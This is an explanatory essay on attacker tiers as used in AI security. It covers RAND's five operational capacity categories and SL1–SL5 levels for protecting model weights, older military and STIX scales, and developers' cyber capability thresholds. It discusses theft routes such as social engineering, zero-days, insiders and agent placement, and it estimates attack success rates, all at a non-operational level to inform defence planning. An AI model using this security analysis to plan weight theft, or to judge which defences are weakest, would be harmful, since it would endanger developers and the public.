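# Attacker Tiers in AI Weight Security and Cyber Capability Thresholds

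## What attacker tiers are and the two questions they answer in AI

An attacker tier is one level on a scale that ranks attackers, or attacks, from least to most capable. The bottom tier is usually a lone amateur with downloaded tools, and the top tier is usually the intelligence services of a few states. Military planners and industrial engineers had such scales years before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. In AI, they now appear in plans for protecting models from theft and in developers' policies on how much hacking ability in a model calls for stronger safeguards.

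### One model, two questions

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. We need a scale of attackers to assess both who could steal the model and what an attacker could do with its help. The scale describes potential thieves in the first case and attackers who use the model in the second.

The theft question concerns the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training a model costs far more than running it. In a study of how to secure weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost, as well as the monitoring and restrictions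 on the developer's own service. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

In the theft question, a tier describes the attacker a developer faces. That attacker may be a state-sponsored group, whose members work for a government or at its direction, or an insider, who has legitimate access to the organisation and acts against it willingly or under pressure. Insiders can be employees, contractors or temporary staff.

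The capability question applies the scale to a different attacker, who may be a person the model helps or the model itself, working without a human operator. The model's help is usually called uplift, meaning the improvement in what a person or group can achieve with the model over what they can achieve without it. Developers include both cases in their cyber capability thresholds. These are the levels of hacking ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body of AI developers, found that these policies typically contain variations on two thresholds. One covers a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other covers a system that carries out an attack from beginning to end without human intervention.

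The people who would gain most from a model are often not the people who could steal it, so the two questions are separate even though a stolen model is dangerous largely because of what it can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. In one passage, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind reasons that actors with low to medium resources would probably gain the most uplift but are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's third category, which includes criminal syndicates and insiders. A developer could therefore worry about novices when it decides what the model may answer, and about foreign intelligence services when it decides how to guard the servers.

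When a developer openly publishes a model's weights, only the capability question still applies. RAND points out that securing particular copies then has no value, so it no longer matters who could steal them. The capability question becomes harder, because the developer cannot recall the model or monitor how people use it.

### Three ways to define a tier

Current definitions of attacker tiers use three kinds of facts about an attacker: its resources, its skill, and the defenses it can defeat. Older security practice has an example of each, though every example also includes facts of another kind.

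Resources are people, time and money. IEC 62443, a series of standards for the control systems that run factories and other industrial plant, has four security levels, each tied to the kind of attacker that it should withstand. In the wording that appears in ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles*, a white paper from an industry alliance, the lowest level covers casual or accidental violations. The three levels above it cover attackers with low, moderate and extended resources. Resources are only one element: each level also names the attacker's means, skills and motivation, and the descriptions assume that these rise together. The wording gives no headcount or budget for "moderate". A table in Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a vendor's guide, offers a gloss, in which low resources mean an isolated individual, moderate resources a hacker group, and extended resources multi-disciplinary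 teams. That is easier to picture, but a hacker group can have three members or three hundred. (IEC 62443 abbreviates its levels SL1 to SL4. RAND uses the same letters for a different scale, and it is RAND's security levels that AI developers usually mean.)

Attackers' skill can be graded by how they obtain the software flaws they exploit. Many use publicly known flaws and hope that the victim has not installed the fix. More capable attackers find flaws themselves. A flaw that the vendor does not know about or has not fixed is called a zero-day, and installing updates promptly does not protect against it. A few attackers go further and create flaws, for instance by tampering with a product before it reaches the customer.

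OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), the current version of a standard language for exchanging information about cyber threats, lists seven levels of attacker sophistication: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. Attackers at the "minimal" level run well-known scripts that they often do not fully understand. Those at the "advanced" level write their own tools but depend on others to discover the weaknesses. Attackers begin to use unknown flaws at the "expert" level, and those at the "strategic" level can corrupt a supply chain.

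OASIS deliberately keeps skill separate from resources, because a highly skilled attacker may have very little money, while an unsophisticated one may have the backing of an organised crime ring. The standard also keeps access separate, using its vocabulary for types of attacker to record whether someone is an insider. A scale of skill alone would rank a talented outsider above a disgruntled administrator with average skills and no budget, even though the administrator can be more dangerous to a developer.

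The specification does not keep skill and resources separate at the highest levels, however. It describes innovators as well-funded professionals working in teams and reserves the "strategic" level for state actors. Both descriptions follow, almost word for word, an earlier scale that mixed skill with resources from the start.

That six-tier scale comes from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Tier I attackers use malicious code that others have written, and Tier II attackers can build their own tools to exploit publicly known flaws. Attackers at Tiers III and IV discover new flaws, and differ mainly in that Tier IV teams are larger and better organised. Tier V attackers are states that plant flaws in commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery. Tier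 VI states combine hacking with everything else their military and intelligence services can do, including bribery, blackmail and physical access, and can run many such operations at once.

The table sets these tiers beside the STIX levels, using the attacker's relation to software flaws as the common measure.

| How the attacker comes by flaws | Defense Science Board tier | STIX sophistication level |
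|---|---|---|
| Runs other people's tools | I | none, minimal, intermediate |
| Builds its own tools for known flaws | II | advanced |
| Discovers new flaws | III, IV | expert, innovator |
| Creates flaws | V, VI | strategic |

The last way to define a tier is by the target the attacker can defeat, which the Defense Science Board's tiers also illustrate. The Board judged that properly executed defences can hold against Tiers I and II, but that closing known flaws is not enough against Tiers III and IV. Attackers at Tiers V and VI can create vulnerabilities even in otherwise strongly protected systems. The Board thought full defence against them was impossible and recommended deterrence as part of the response.

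Its example of the highest class is a Soviet bugging operation that predates the internet. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad contained lookalike support bars, installed by Soviet engineers, that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans learned of the operation only through a tip from an allied service. Even then, about 25 National Security Agency engineers worked six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the modification. Staff could not have protected themselves by using the typewriters carefully, because the machines were already compromised when they arrived.

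Defining tiers by target has a serious weakness, as the same report shows. The Defense Science Board recorded that the US Department of Defense's red teams, staff who attack its own systems as a test, invariably got into its networks with Tier I and II methods. Getting into a military network therefore proved little about the attacker. A defeated target is evidence of a high tier only if it was hardened, meaning that its defences were well above the ordinary standard, and no common measure fixes how far above. AI developers face the same problem. Several of their thresholds refer to "hardened" systems or "state of the art" security, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that there is limited consensus on what counts as a security best practice.

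The sophistication of an attack is also an unreliable guide to the attacker's tier. Capable states use the simplest method that will work, partly to avoid exposing their better ones, so a developer whose logs show only clumsy phishing emails cannot conclude that only unskilled attackers want its weights. States also sometimes work through proxies, and the Defense Science Board warned that this gives mid-tier groups access to high-tier capabilities. A group that uses an advanced tool may therefore be less capable than the group that built it.

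### Why AI policy took up tiers

General guidance on computer security had been moving away from fixed levels. According to RAND, broad frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, came to let each organisation define its own requirements. A bakery and a bank can therefore protect themselves differently, but two organisations can also both claim robust security and mean very different things by it. RAND thought this acceptable, perhaps even beneficial, where a firm mainly risks its own money.

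RAND argued that leading AI developers are not in that position. If someone steals a model with dangerous capabilities, the harm may fall on people outside the company who had no say in how it guarded the model, so one security team's unusual judgement can have wide consequences. Several developers had published policies that promised stronger security as their models became more capable. These policies often named the attackers to be stopped but did not yet set out concrete plans for stopping them. Governments that wanted to hold developers to such promises, whether through regulation or voluntary agreements, needed a way to tell what a given measure would achieve. RAND called for developers, policymakers and others with a stake to reach a "shared understanding" of how security measures translate into actual security.

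Attacker tiers may help outsiders judge whether an AI developer's security is sufficient. Outsiders cannot easily judge this from a list of measures such as "We encrypt the weights and restrict access." With tiers, the developer can instead make a claim about outcomes that a minister can understand and an expert can dispute, such as "Our security should stop a criminal syndicate but not a leading intelligence service." RAND accordingly sorted attack operations into five operational capacity categories and defined a level of protection to match each.

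Attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access to the organisation, and RAND acknowledges that it simplifies by combining all five into a single scale. Each category is defined to include every capacity of the categories below it. Real attackers don't always fit this order. An administrator, for example, may have extensive access but only average skills and no budget. RAND says the scale is for rough comparison, and that a developer should adjust its defences where the threats it expects differ from the category. This is reasonable for a security team planning its own defences, but harder for a regulator, who has to apply the same definitions to several companies.

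### A test for definitions

If tiers are meant to give people a shared understanding, a simple way to check a definition is to see whether two careful people can apply it to the same case and agree.

Many current definitions are hard to interpret consistently. After reviewing the developers' policies, Zhang asked what qualifies someone as an expert, what it means to be well-resourced, and where low skill ends and medium skill begins. Numbers reduce this ambiguity. A passage in the same collection from Magic, an AI company, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in computing trying to break critical infrastructure. Readers may still disagree about "talented" and about the "substantial chance" of success that the passage also requires, but not about the time or the money.

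Even with a well-made scale, two careful readers can place the same attacker in different tiers. In the Defense Science Board's table, an attacker who writes working tools for published flaws but has never discovered a new flaw belongs in Tier II. The same chapter opens by dividing attackers into three classes of two tiers each, and it describes the lowest class, Tiers I and II, as people who rely on others for their malicious code. This attacker writes their own code, so that description excludes them from Tier II.

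A definition needs to measure something important as well as produce agreement among the people who apply it. Some policies use the amount of computing used to train a model as a signal of danger. The Frontier Model Forum rates this the most straightforward kind of threshold to measure, but adds that more computing does not always mean more risk. Two auditors could calculate the same figure for a model without learning whether it can break into a computer system.

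## How to place an attack in RAND's five categories

Each of RAND's five operational capacity categories specifies a number of people, a length of time and a budget, so two careful readers have a fair chance of agreeing where an attack belongs. RAND defined the categories in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions unchanged and applied them to the theft of research techniques.

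### The definitions and how to read them

The table lists the elements that define each category. "Infrastructure" means the servers, tools and other attack equipment that the attacker already has when the operation starts. "Access" covers a way into the target organisation and the use of state powers.

| Category and RAND's title | People and skill | Time | Budget, up to | Infrastructure | Access |
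|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None | None to the organisation |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal | None to the organisation |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced information security professionals, or an insider with far less expertise and money | Several months | $1 million | Major | None for outsiders; significant access to sensitive resources for insiders |
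| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in various professions, such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in such professions, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | State resources as in OC4, and access developed over decades |

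Each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one in its row, so an attack does not have to match the row item by item. Four unusually good people could run an OC3 operation if they could achieve about as much as the ten professionals in the definition.

RAND classifies operations, and the same attacker can run operations in several categories. A mass, untargeted attack by experienced hackers, which RAND calls "spray and pray", is OC1. An attack by a capable hacker group is OC2 when it is untargeted or a low priority for the group. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. When someone calls a group "an OC4 actor", they usually mean the most that it could do. A developer also has to judge how much effort the group would spend on this particular target.

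An attack's category depends on the people, time, money, infrastructure and access in RAND's definition, rather than on the category's title, which RAND offers only as an intuitive example. Although OC3's title mentions crime syndicates, an email from a famous syndicate is not necessarily an OC3 operation. RAND also calls the institutions in OC4 "leading" in its list of definitions and "major" in the heading of its scoring table, but this difference doesn't affect how an attack is categorized.

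The categories are cumulative, so anyone planning for a foreign intelligence service at OC4 should assume it can also do whatever a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee can do.

RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, so real operations will fall between them. Readers have to choose the category that "best fits", which leaves room for judgement, especially where the gaps between categories are widest.

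### What the numbers come to

The definitions are easier to compare in person-years (the number of people multiplied by the years each spends). Converting them requires some assumptions, because RAND does not specify how many days "several" means or how many years "years" means. The figures below assume a working year of 50 five-day weeks.

| Category | Assumed duration | Person-years | Budget per person-year | Budget relative to the category below |
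|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 5 working days | 0.02 | $50,000 | n/a |
| OC2 | 5 weeks | 0.1 | $100,000 | 10 times |
| OC3 | 6 months | 5 | $200,000 | 100 times |
| OC4 | 1 year | 100 | $100,000 | 10 times |
| OC5 | 3 years | 3,000 | about $333,000 | 100 times |

The budget ceiling grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Labour grows by factors of 5, 50, 20 and 30 over the same four steps. An operation with $50 million has five times the ceiling for OC4 and a twentieth of the ceiling for OC5. If we classified by budget alone and chose the proportionally nearest ceiling, the line between OC3 and OC4 would fall at about $3 million and the line between OC4 and OC5 at $100 million. RAND gives no such rule, and two readers using their own rules could easily disagree about an operation of this size.

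Some of the figures depend heavily on the assumed durations. If "several months" means three, OC3 comes to 2.5 person-years at $400,000 each. If "years" means five, the OC5 figure drops to $200,000. OC4 needs no such assumption because its definition specifies a year, and 100 people for a year on $10 million is $100,000 each. An OC4 operation therefore has less money per person-year than an OC3 operation if "several months" means anything less than twelve.

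This seems odd for a higher category, and $100,000 is not much to cover a year of an experienced specialist's time and the operation's purchases. The budget is probably low because the state has already paid for much of what it uses. RAND similarly notes that for states that routinely develop and reuse their tools, one more attack costs much less than the total, which includes the cost of building those tools. The definition does not specify whether the budget includes salaries, and a reader who leaves them out will reach a different figure. Either way, budget is a poor way to distinguish OC4 from OC3, because OC4 differs mainly in its larger workforce, wider range of professions, infrastructure and state legal powers.

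RAND claims that the top nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At full size, 100 of them would take 10,000 person-years and $1 billion. RAND cites a US Department of Defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, so the United States could at least afford them. RAND also cites a report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but it doesn't give the size of each one.

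A smaller power could regularly run OC4 operations and still struggle to pay for one at the top of OC5. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends around $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on cyber operations. If that is an annual figure, it would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations a year at the full $10 million each, while a single $1 billion operation spread over three years would use up roughly 40 to 80 per cent of it each year.

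### Two outside teams

A hypothetical crew of eight experienced criminals spends four months and $600,000 trying to steal one developer's weights. They already run their own servers and attack tools, and they know nobody inside the company. This attack clearly falls in OC3. The crew's size, time and budget are within OC3's limits and well beyond OC2's, and its infrastructure and lack of inside access also fit OC3.

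If the same crew spends two weeks sending an identical fraudulent email to ten thousand companies, one of which happens to be the developer, the operation belongs in OC2 because it is untargeted, even though the people and their skills have not changed. The developer would be wrong to record an OC3 attack because it recognised the crew's name in its logs.

A small team with a large budget is harder to place. Suppose six experienced professionals have eight months, $40 million from a private backer, and no state support. They have enough people and time for OC3, but their budget is four times the ceiling for OC4. Judged by money alone, they would belong in OC5, which describes a thousand specialists working for years. They have about $10 million per person-year, 50 times the figure for OC3 in the table.

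The placement depends on whether the money makes six people comparable to the hundred in OC4. They could buy tools and knowledge of software flaws that they would not have found themselves. They could also hire contractors, but those contractors would count toward the size of the operation. They would find it much harder to buy legal cover or the ability to intercept a country's communications. I would place them in OC3 and note that their supply of software flaws may be closer to that of OC4. A more cautious reader could choose OC4, which RAND's wording does not rule out. The definitions work well when people, time and money rise together. When one is out of line with the others, the category is only useful if the person who chose it records which one.

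### The insider in OC3

In the last invented case, a senior researcher decides to copy her employer's weights. She works alone, has no training in hacking, and spends a weekend and $500. Her operation fits OC1 in headcount, time and money, and she may lack even the limited expertise that OC1 assumes. But RAND puts her in OC3, alongside world-renowned criminal groups and well-resourced terrorist organisations.

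RAND says it groups the insider with the other attackers in her category because robust defence against them takes a comparable level of investment, although the specific measures overlap only partly. It does not argue that her access makes up for her lack of skill. Her place on the scale therefore depends on how much it costs to stop her, while the rest of the scale ranks operations by the attacker's capabilities.

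This makes practical sense because outsiders often get in by taking over an employee's account or device, and then look much like an insider. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from such attackers. If a developer must limit what trusted employees can do with the weights in order to stop a crime syndicate, those limits also help stop the researcher.

The claim about cost is less well supported. RAND gives no cost figures with it, and only two of the 32 experts it interviewed specialised in insider threats. Even if the two defences cost about the same separately, a developer aiming at SL3, RAND's matching level of protection, has to pay for both, because RAND recommends all the measures needed against any attacker in the group. The less the measures overlap, the more both together cost compared with either defence alone.

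The grouping also doesn't fully fit the rule that the categories are cumulative. OC3 as a whole follows the rule, because the criminal groups in it can do anything an OC2 hacker can, but the researcher is an exception. A competent lone hacker in OC2 could break into systems that she could not, so placing her in OC3 overstates her skill, though it correctly reflects the threat her access poses.

How dangerous she is also depends on what she wants to take. RAND assumed that the weights of leading models are terabytes in size, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A research technique may have no such protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and warn that a technique can be stolen through one knowledgeable employee alone. They nevertheless reprinted RAND's 2024 explanation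 for the grouping. Insiders and crime syndicates may still cost about the same to stop when the target is an idea in someone's head, but that would need a new argument, since limits on copying large files no longer help.

The same actions by the researcher can also fall into a different category. If a foreign intelligence service recruited her, or placed her in the company years earlier, she is part of a larger operation that belongs in OC4 or OC5. The company may see the same login and the same copied file in either case, so investigators should treat OC3 as provisional until they know whether she acted alone.

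I think the grouping is workable for planning defences, but it is poor for describing an attack, because "OC3" could mean either ten professionals with $1 million or one employee with a password. Adding one word, as in "OC3, insider" or "OC3, external", would remove most of the ambiguity.

### How RAND estimated what each category can do

The definitions list an operation's resources. RAND also asked experts what an operation could achieve with them. Six of the 32 experts worked on information security for governments, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Four more were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies, and two were the specialists in insider threats. (RAND's concluding chapter gives the total as 31, but this breakdown adds up to 32.) More than half of the experts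 therefore worked, or had worked, for the kind of company RAND was advising.

RAND asked about 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. They range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. A vector generally made the list if RAND could find a real attack that had used it. RAND also included some vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said had been used in real cases, though there was no public evidence.

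Each route then received a score from 1 to 5 for each category. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's drafts, and discussed the scores at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published scores show the rough centre of opinion. RAND says they are not mathematical averages, partly because some experts answered in words or ranges.

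Three rows of the resulting table show how differently the routes behave.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Attackers in all five categories can succeed through deception, and even an amateur has about a 50 per cent chance. The ability to find an unknown software flaw separates OC2 from OC3. Placing an agent in the company is largely limited to states. A crime syndicate has at most a 20 per cent chance of doing it, while a top-priority state operation has a chance of more than 80 per cent.

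Counting the feasible routes across the whole table gives a better sense of the distance between categories. RAND treats a route as feasible when its score is above 1. Of the 38 routes, 10 are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. If we count only the routes with more than a 60 per cent chance of success, the numbers are 0, 2, 13, 18 and 29. Both counts rise sharply from OC2 to OC3. The budget increases a hundredfold at that step and insiders also enter the scale, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the rise is due to each.

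RAND scored the most capable actor in each category for each attack route. The score for direct physical access to sensitive systems, for example, rises from 1 at OC2 to 3 at OC3. The experts may have had in mind an employee with a key card or a gang of burglars, so a developer that trusts its staff but fears criminals cannot use the score to separate the two risks.

In RAND's table, nine attack routes score 1 for every category up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND's text counts eight. Six of the nine involve physical force and intrusion or the manipulation of people and organisations, including armed break-ins, military takeover and candidate placement. Much of what sets states apart in the table is therefore their capacity for these kinds of attack rather than better hacking, and a developer that prepares for OC4 only by hiring more software security engineers will miss these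 routes.

The table also helps to place the team of six with $40 million. Direct access to zero-days at scale scores 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4, as do eavesdropping and wiretaps. The team's money might raise its score for zero-days to 4, but would probably not help much with wiretaps, which are easier with a state's access to communications networks. Scoring the team row by row takes longer than choosing one category, but it shows the developer which defences to strengthen.

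### What the scores assume

The scores are for an attack on an average technology company with only the security that is available everywhere, equivalent to SL1, RAND's lowest protection level. If the route is to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defence. Attacks on a developer with better security should be less likely to succeed than the table shows, though RAND does not estimate by how much.

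"Success" means progress towards the weights, and a full theft may need several successes in a row. Suppose an attack requires three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing all three is about 34 per cent. A 4 in the table therefore does not mean a 70 per cent chance of losing the weights. But the attacker needs only one complete route, and a developer that has closed one may have left another open.

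Each score also refers to one operation against one target, so an attack with a low score can still be likely to succeed if many attackers try it. An amateur's attack with a 10 per cent chance of success would score 1, but twenty independent attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. This matters most for OC1 and OC2, whose operations are the cheapest to repeat.

The estimate also includes the attacker's willingness. RAND asked for the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks. Military takeover scores 1 for OC4 and only 2 for OC5. A major army could seize an office building, so the low score presumably reflects how unlikely a government would be to order this to steal a model. Willingness could change much faster than capability in a war, or if a government thought a model was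 decisive.

RAND meant the scores to describe what was feasible in 2024 and marked several rows as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific routes. The definitions use numbers of people and don't specify how to count AI agents that do part of the work.

In a similar exercise for research techniques, built around a May 2025 workshop, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had 20 experts assess 44 attack vectors. The experts judged several routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, social engineering and compromised software suppliers. These routes require little skill because they rely mainly on the defender's mistakes. In 2024, RAND had given attacks through outside code in a company's software a score of 1 for OC1.

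The change could mean that such attacks have become easier, but the two exercises differ too much for their scores to show a trend. Techniques exist in more places than weights do, so a minor breach is more likely to reveal something useful. The scoring also differed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe collecting yes-or-no answers and converting the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore shows that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that it is likely to succeed.

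### Why the top categories are the least certain

The experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence, where states have the greatest advantage. They disagreed especially about access to zero-days at scale and about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as the signals it gives off. When RAND asked what would stop the strongest attackers, some experts thought its third level of protection would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. A single published score for OC5 can therefore hide wide disagreement among the experts.

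More public data would be of limited help, because many of the most advanced attacks are missing from the public record. RAND notes that most intrusions by the stealthiest groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on published cases would therefore include most of the clumsy operations but few of the best ones, making OC4 and OC5 look weaker than they are. RAND also expects states to have methods that outside experts have not yet thought of, and the list of 38 routes can't include those.

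This is a good reason to ask people with access to secret information, but their answers are hard to check. RAND's rule for resolving disputes was to disregard expert claims that existing evidence directly contradicted. Its example is a claim that a category cannot carry out an attack when several actors in that category already have. Such evidence can prove that a score is too low, but it is much harder to prove that a score is too high, because attackers who were very good at hiding would also leave no known cases. If the scores for OC5 are too high, outsiders have little means of finding out.

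RAND thinks underestimating the threat is the more likely error. It also says that most of its analysis assumes a foreign state that has to work in secret. Weights would be significantly harder to protect than the scores imply if the developer were in a country whose own intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

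## How to choose and state which attackers the weights are protected against

RAND's categories describe attacks, but a developer also has to decide which of those attacks its security should stop and state that choice in terms outsiders can check. RAND offers five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks in the operational capacity category of the same number. Each level pairs a set of security measures with the results experts expect from them, but RAND leaves others to decide which level a given model needs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each decided differently, and only Google states its targets mainly in RAND's terms.

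### How RAND builds the levels

RAND gathered possible measures from government guidance, security reports, academic papers and its expert interviews, then used its feasibility scores to sort them into levels. It places a measure against a particular attack at the lowest level whose matching category scores above 1 for that attack, which means the attack has a more than 20 per cent chance of success.

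Deceiving employees scores 3 for OC1, so defences against it start at SL1. RAND's list for that level includes basic security training for new staff and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Finding individual zero-days scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so defences against it start at SL2. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for OC1 through OC3 and 3 for OC4, so measures aimed specifically at it start at SL4, where RAND adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

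The rule gives only a starting point. RAND and its experts then revised the lists through discussion and compromise, with no fixed formula, considering how measures work together and how many layers of defence a system needs in case one fails. Physical security may be an example of these revisions. Direct physical access to sensitive systems scores 1 for OC2 and 3 for OC3, so the rule alone would put defences against it at SL3, but RAND already asks for guarded data centres and logged visitors at SL2. Those measures may be there to stop other physical attacks, or the experts may have thought them basic. Either way, nobody can rebuild the levels from the score table alone, and a developer that disputes one score cannot work out which measures it may drop.

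Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives RAND's claim for each level and a few of the measures that the level adds.

| Level | What RAND claims for the system | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication, access logs, fairly frequent software updates | No number given |
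| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers, external security reviews | No number given |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart crime syndicates or insider threats | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by more than one person | 2 |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, a security team able to find zero-days | 4 |
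| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

The limit on outgoing data at SL4 can help even after a break-in. If the hardware lets out no more than one megabyte a second, an attacker who has reached a one-terabyte model needs more than eleven days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely hamper legitimate use.

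The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a limit as low as a few tens of people, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests restricting what people with access can do. If researchers can run experiments on the weights only through software that never gives them a full copy, the number of researchers matters less.

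A developer that claims a level should also specify which copies of the weights the claim covers, because a thief can target the least protected one. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, public service, and deployment at another organisation that runs the model on its own machines. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, so a developer with excellent software security and an unguarded backup cannot credibly claim SL3.

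### How strong the claims are

RAND does not quantify "likely" or "most". An SL4 system could stop 51 or 99 per cent of standard state operations and satisfy "most" in the ordinary sense either way.

The claim for SL5 is weaker still, because RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim such a system would stop the operations, not that it probably would. In the introduction to the same chapter, however, RAND describes SL5 as a system "protected from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". A developer that uses this description promises far more than one that uses the definition.

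The weak wording at SL5 matches what RAND thought possible. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of its listed measures did not exist yet, and RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies to implement them all.

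The claim for SL2 is limited in a different way, because it doesn't cover insiders, such as the developer's own staff. RAND leaves them out at that level even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system there.

### From one operation to many

Repeated attempts can make a low feasibility score misleading, and they also weaken a claim to a security level. Suppose a developer's security stops 95 per cent of the OC4 operations against it, a share most readers would accept as "most". Each operation has a 5 per cent chance of success. If 20 independent operations target the developer, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent.

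| Chance of success per operation | At least one success in 5 attempts | In 20 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.26% | 1% | 5% | 23% |

A developer that wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights to 20 such operations has to keep each one's chance of success to about 0.26 per cent, or roughly one in 390. Twenty is a plausible number for OC4, given how many such operations RAND thinks the top states can run in a year. Those states have many other targets, but several of them may be interested in the same AI developer at once.

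The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but attacks on the same company are not fully independent. In an extreme case, the 5 per cent is the chance that the company has a single fatal weakness that every attacker would find. All 20 attempts would then succeed or fail together, so the total risk would stay at 5 per cent. If the attackers use unrelated methods, the risk is closer to 64 per cent. Failed attacks also change the odds for later attempts, because the developer may fix the weaknesses they exposed and the attackers may learn from their mistakes.

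Testing cannot establish a rate as low as 0.26 per cent. About 1,150 independent test attacks would all have to fail before a developer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was no higher. At SL3, RAND asks for tests by an elite and well-funded outside team, which can find weaknesses but cannot run a thousand realistic thefts, so the figure will remain a judgement. The developer can still state how many operations it planned for, and over what period, so outsiders can see whether it considered the problem.

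### What three developers promise

Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025), has the most detailed list of attackers. The list is for ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", whose security standard aims to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic expected that meeting this standard would require about 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

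The attackers in scope are hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days. It chose this boundary by considering which attackers the model would make more dangerous, and expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm.

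That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it covers only the thief's own use of the weights. A state agency that gains little from a model could pass it to an allied militia that gains a great deal, or another thief could steal it from the agency.

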